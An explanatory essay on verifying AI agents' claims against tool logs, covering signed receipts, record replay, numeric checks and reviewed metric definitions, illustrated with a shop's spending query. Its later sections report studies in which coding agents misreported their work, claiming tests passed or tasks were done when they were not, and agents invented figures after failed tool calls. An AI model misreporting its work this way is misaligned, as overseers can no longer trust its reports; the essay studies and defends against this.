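Suppose the shop's agent reported 380 euros on 1 April, and in June an accountant wants to know where the figure came from. If the model had answered without a tool, the accountant could only have asked it to explain itself, and models often misdescribe their own reasoning. But the agent queried a database, so the company can keep a record like this one, shortened here:

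```json
{
  "call_id": "0412",
  "tool": "shop_database",
  "query": "SELECT SUM(o.amount_eur) AS total_eur ... WHERE o.ship_region = 'north' ...",
  "result": {"total_eur": 380},
  "status": "ok",
  "time": "2026-04-01T09:12:04Z"
}
```

The software that ran the model's query also recorded it. An accountant who knows the database will soon notice `ship_region` in that record, even if the model left the delivery region out of its explanation.

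### Records the model can't forge

A log is good evidence only if the model can't write or alter it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to ensure this. When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and the main facts in them. The receipt also holds a hash of the input and output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If an agent says it searched a mailbox but there is no receipt, the search never happened.

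Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers, two thirds of which contained planted errors. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Real errors are probably subtler than planted ones. A developer also has to decide which facts to record for each tool, and an answer can pass even if it misleadingly paraphrases output that wasn't recorded.

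*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a similar system that keeps the receipts outside the model's process and has no function for signing a model's prose. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that two of four vendors, Anthropic and Google, already offer a limited kind of signature. The vendor can use it to confirm that its own model produced a message, but an outside auditor can't.

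### Replaying a record and rerunning a query

Genuine records can still mislead if somebody attaches them to the wrong answer, for example by citing February's query for the March total. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this with a single record that ties the exact words of a claim to the source passage behind it, the version of the source, and the steps that led to the claim. Software detected 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps they made between genuine records. When the system stored citations and a log separately, it detected only 18% of the swaps that moved a record to a different claim.

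Rechecking a stored record took 1.31 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent's steps took 16.88 seconds, about 13,000 times as long. The quick check shows that nobody has changed or swapped the record, while a rerun shows whether the same steps still give the same result.

Reruns are hard to interpret when the data change. Suppose a correct query gives 300 euros on 1 April. Later that month, a customer returns order 1 and the shop marks it as cancelled, so the same query gives 200 euros in June. To repeat the original calculation, the accountant needs the data as they stood on 1 April. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that read company filings, dealt with this by freezing a set of 2,163 documents. A company can do the same with its database, but it has to pay for the storage and may not be allowed to keep some personal data long enough.

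### What a complete log can't settle

The log contains the tool result, so software can largely check the agent's answer against it. The log may also include the manager's question, but not what she meant by "northern customers". Even with a perfect record, an overseer can confirm only that the agent ran the delivery-region query, not that this query matched what she meant.

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, makes this point formally for tool calls in general. A checker that has a full list of the available tools and the arguments they accept can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a call with an argument the tool doesn't accept, or a value of the wrong type. But if the model chooses the wrong tool and fills in valid arguments, the call is identical to one that another user might have wanted. Only the user's intention distinguishes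 the two, and the checker has no access to it. The delivery-region query is an example, because the shop's shipping manager might ask for exactly that total.

For a similar reason, Hu and colleagues first use software to verify that a record is intact, then use a separate test to decide whether the source supports the claim. In one trial, the records were intact, but a simple word-matching test accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had written to fool it.

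A tool's wording can also mislead a checker. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared clear tool outputs with versions that left out important information. In one case, the tool reported finding 20 documents from 1920, and the agent told the user that the archive contained exactly 20. That answer matches the output, but a search that stops after 20 results would produce the same output if the archive held 200. The verifying models reversed most of their judgements when the researchers gave them the clear outputs.

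### Comparing the answer with the result

To check an answer automatically, a program has to find each figure in it, find the logged value that the figure is supposed to report, and compare the two. The second step is difficult. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) linked numbers in summaries of basketball games to equal numbers in the statistics. Only 35% to 46% of the links were right, because the same number often appears in several places.

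It works better if the model marks where each number came from. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, has the model attach an identifier to each figure. The identifier points to a stored entry that gives the value, its unit, and what it measures, for whom and when. Software compares the figure with the entry and marks it as verified if it matches under a rule chosen in advance. If the logged value is 300 euros, the rules work like this:

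| Rule | What passes |
|---|---|
| Exact match | "300 euros" |
| Match after rounding to the nearest hundred | "300 euros", but also "330 euros" |
| Agreed ways of writing large numbers | "0.3 thousand euros" |
| Approximate match, with a word such as "about" | "about 310 euros", if the rule allows 5% |

For approximate figures, the condition is

|stated − logged| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |logged|),

where δ is a fixed allowance and ρ a proportional one. If δ is 5 euros and ρ is 5%, anything from 285 to 315 euros passes. Strict rules reject harmless rounding, and loose ones let errors through. The model can't add the verified mark itself, but if it forgets an identifier, a correct number will appear without a mark.

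A number can also match the log but mean something different from what the answer claims. NumTrace therefore checks the digits and the meaning separately. In one question, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares in a games company the Point72 group of investment firms held. It answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645.

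Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the figures that the program could score, 95% to 99% had the right digits and 85% to 95% had the right meaning. Of the figures that failed any check, 67.5% to 81.8% had the right digits but the wrong meaning. Group holdings were the hardest: about 91% of those figures passed the check on digits, but fewer than half passed the check on meaning.

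Some of these errors were in the units. One filing gave an amount of 542 dollars, and Claude reported it as 0.54 million. The digits agree, so only a check on units can catch this error.

Totals and percentages that the agent calculates are harder to check because they don't appear in any tool result. If the agent tells the manager that spending has risen by 20% since February, a program checking this needs the two numbers the agent compared. It could search the log for any pair that gives 20%, but 30 logged numbers can be paired in 870 ways (counting order), so it might well find a match by chance. NumTrace has each agent record its formula and inputs, and then repeats the calculation. An agent can still do the right arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which accounted for 39 of Claude's 90 errors of meaning.

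A program that checks only the figures in an answer cannot check a summary such as "Sales in the north held up well", which contains no figures. It will also miss a row that the agent left out, which was the usual fault in Hoang's flight tables. Comparing the number of rows would catch the missing row.

The checking program can be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in an early version of theirs. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate for meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed. The program also depended on 216 written rules about what the numbers in filings mean. The researchers had to choose 194 of these themselves, and other reasonable choices would have changed some of the expected answers. An organization that wants to check meaning automatically has to write down its own definitions.

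### Long tasks and long logs

After a long task, the agent's final report to the user covers very little of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 logged actions, and the median final report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Reports have to be shorter than logs, but some also made claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. At two minutes per action, reading a typical log would take about two hours.

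Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done", although the user's request was still unfinished. Everything in the log was genuine, and an overseer who checked only that the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

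Dealing with an admitted false claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes), not counting the time users spent reading or thinking.

Models can read logs much faster than people can, but how accurately they check claims against those logs depends on the model and its instructions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, judge whether logs supported agents' claims. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. Yang, He and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 2,356 claims, about 480 of which were unfaithful, judging by the reported figures. When told which kinds of mismatch to look for, the model found 87% of the unfaithful claims and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% and was right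 about 79% of those it flagged.

Overseers who can check only some reports should start with those that claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

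Models can also help people search a record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves every step, and separate audit agents that can read and rerun the saved work. Scientists who worked with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the research by hand. The manual reviewers had only the paper and the code, so part of the gain probably came from access to the full record. An audit agent also found that the research agent had looked at test data while developing a model. Because the system had saved its earlier states, the researchers could return to a point before the fault and repeat the work.

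Auditors are less good at judging whether a program does what somebody asked. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models look for faults in test tasks for scientific agents. One task was to compute a statistic about genes, but the expert's reference program first removed some genes by a rule that wasn't in the instructions. The best single model found 13 of 24 issues that experts had corrected, and five models together found 20. Full logs can help here too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding agents' complete transcripts to a similar audit raised the share of faults that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another set of tasks, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, the benefit was inconsistent.

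### Leaving less to check

A company can also design the agent to leave an overseer less to check. Sending the tool's output directly to the user, as Hoang's flight-search agent does, removes copying errors, but the user gets a table instead of an explanation, and somebody still has to check anything the model writes beside it.

Symbolic references allow more natural prose. The model writes "Northern customers spent {{ total_eur }} in March", and software replaces the reference with "300 euros" from the tool result. A reader can point at the figure to see where it came from. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with 60 people, they checked a text in 20% less time with the references than without them. They found no more errors, but felt slightly more confident.

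The method also makes writing harder for the model. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the basketball summaries were somewhat worse than ordinary ones, and in some tests up to 4% of texts contained a reference that the software couldn't fill in. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. The words around a reference can still be wrong. For example, the model could write the wrong unit, such as "dollars", after a correct 300, so the software should insert the unit along with the number.

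For failed calls, a company can require the status line (OK or FAILED) that greatly reduced fabrication in Sethi and Kenzhebayev's test. But some responses correctly declared a failure and then gave a false reason for it, so a correct status line doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is true.

None of these designs helps if the query is wrong. For that, the company can write and review a definition of each measure before anyone asks about it. The shop's definition of spending might be:

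```yaml
measure: customer_spending
value: sum of orders.amount_eur, counting each order once
region: customers.region
exclude: orders with status 'cancelled'
unit: euros
```

The agent then only has to choose the measure, the region and the month, and software builds the SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* explains that a semantic layer can hold such definitions and limit which joins and filters a query uses. The definition records part of what the manager means in a form that software can enforce, so an auditor can check mechanically whether a query followed it.

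Written definitions improve accuracy even when software doesn't enforce them. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, giving three models a document of business definitions raised their accuracy on 100 retail questions by 17 to 23 percentage points. The study comes from Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. *GROUND* (2026) describes a system that uses software to enforce approved definitions. The model still has to recognise when a measure has no definition and decide whether to ask the user, and it doesn't always do so.

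Definitions make the agent less flexible. Somebody has to write and update them, and they won't cover unusual questions, such as how much customers who moved north during March spent. The agent must then refuse or write its own query, which brings back the original risk. It can also choose the wrong measure, such as one for deliveries. A manager who counts cancelled orders will be misled by a query that follows every rule, unless the answer includes the definition.

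The table below applies these checks and two earlier ones to the shop's errors. The earlier checks are comparing the sum for both regions with the accounts and telling the manager which choices were built into the query. The table assumes that the agent chooses the right measure and that software builds the query from that measure's definition. In the last row, the database returned an unreadable value and the agent made up a total of 280 euros.

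| Error | Compare the answer with the log | Use a reviewed definition | Compare the total with the accounts | Tell the manager the query's choices | Require a status line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 euros (cancelled order included) | no | yes | yes | only if the agent mentions cancelled orders | no |
| 380 euros (delivery region used) | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 500 euros (order counted twice) | no | yes | yes | unlikely | no |
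| 300 dollars instead of euros | yes, if the program checks units | no | no | no | no |
| 280 euros invented after a failed call | yes | no | no | no | usually |
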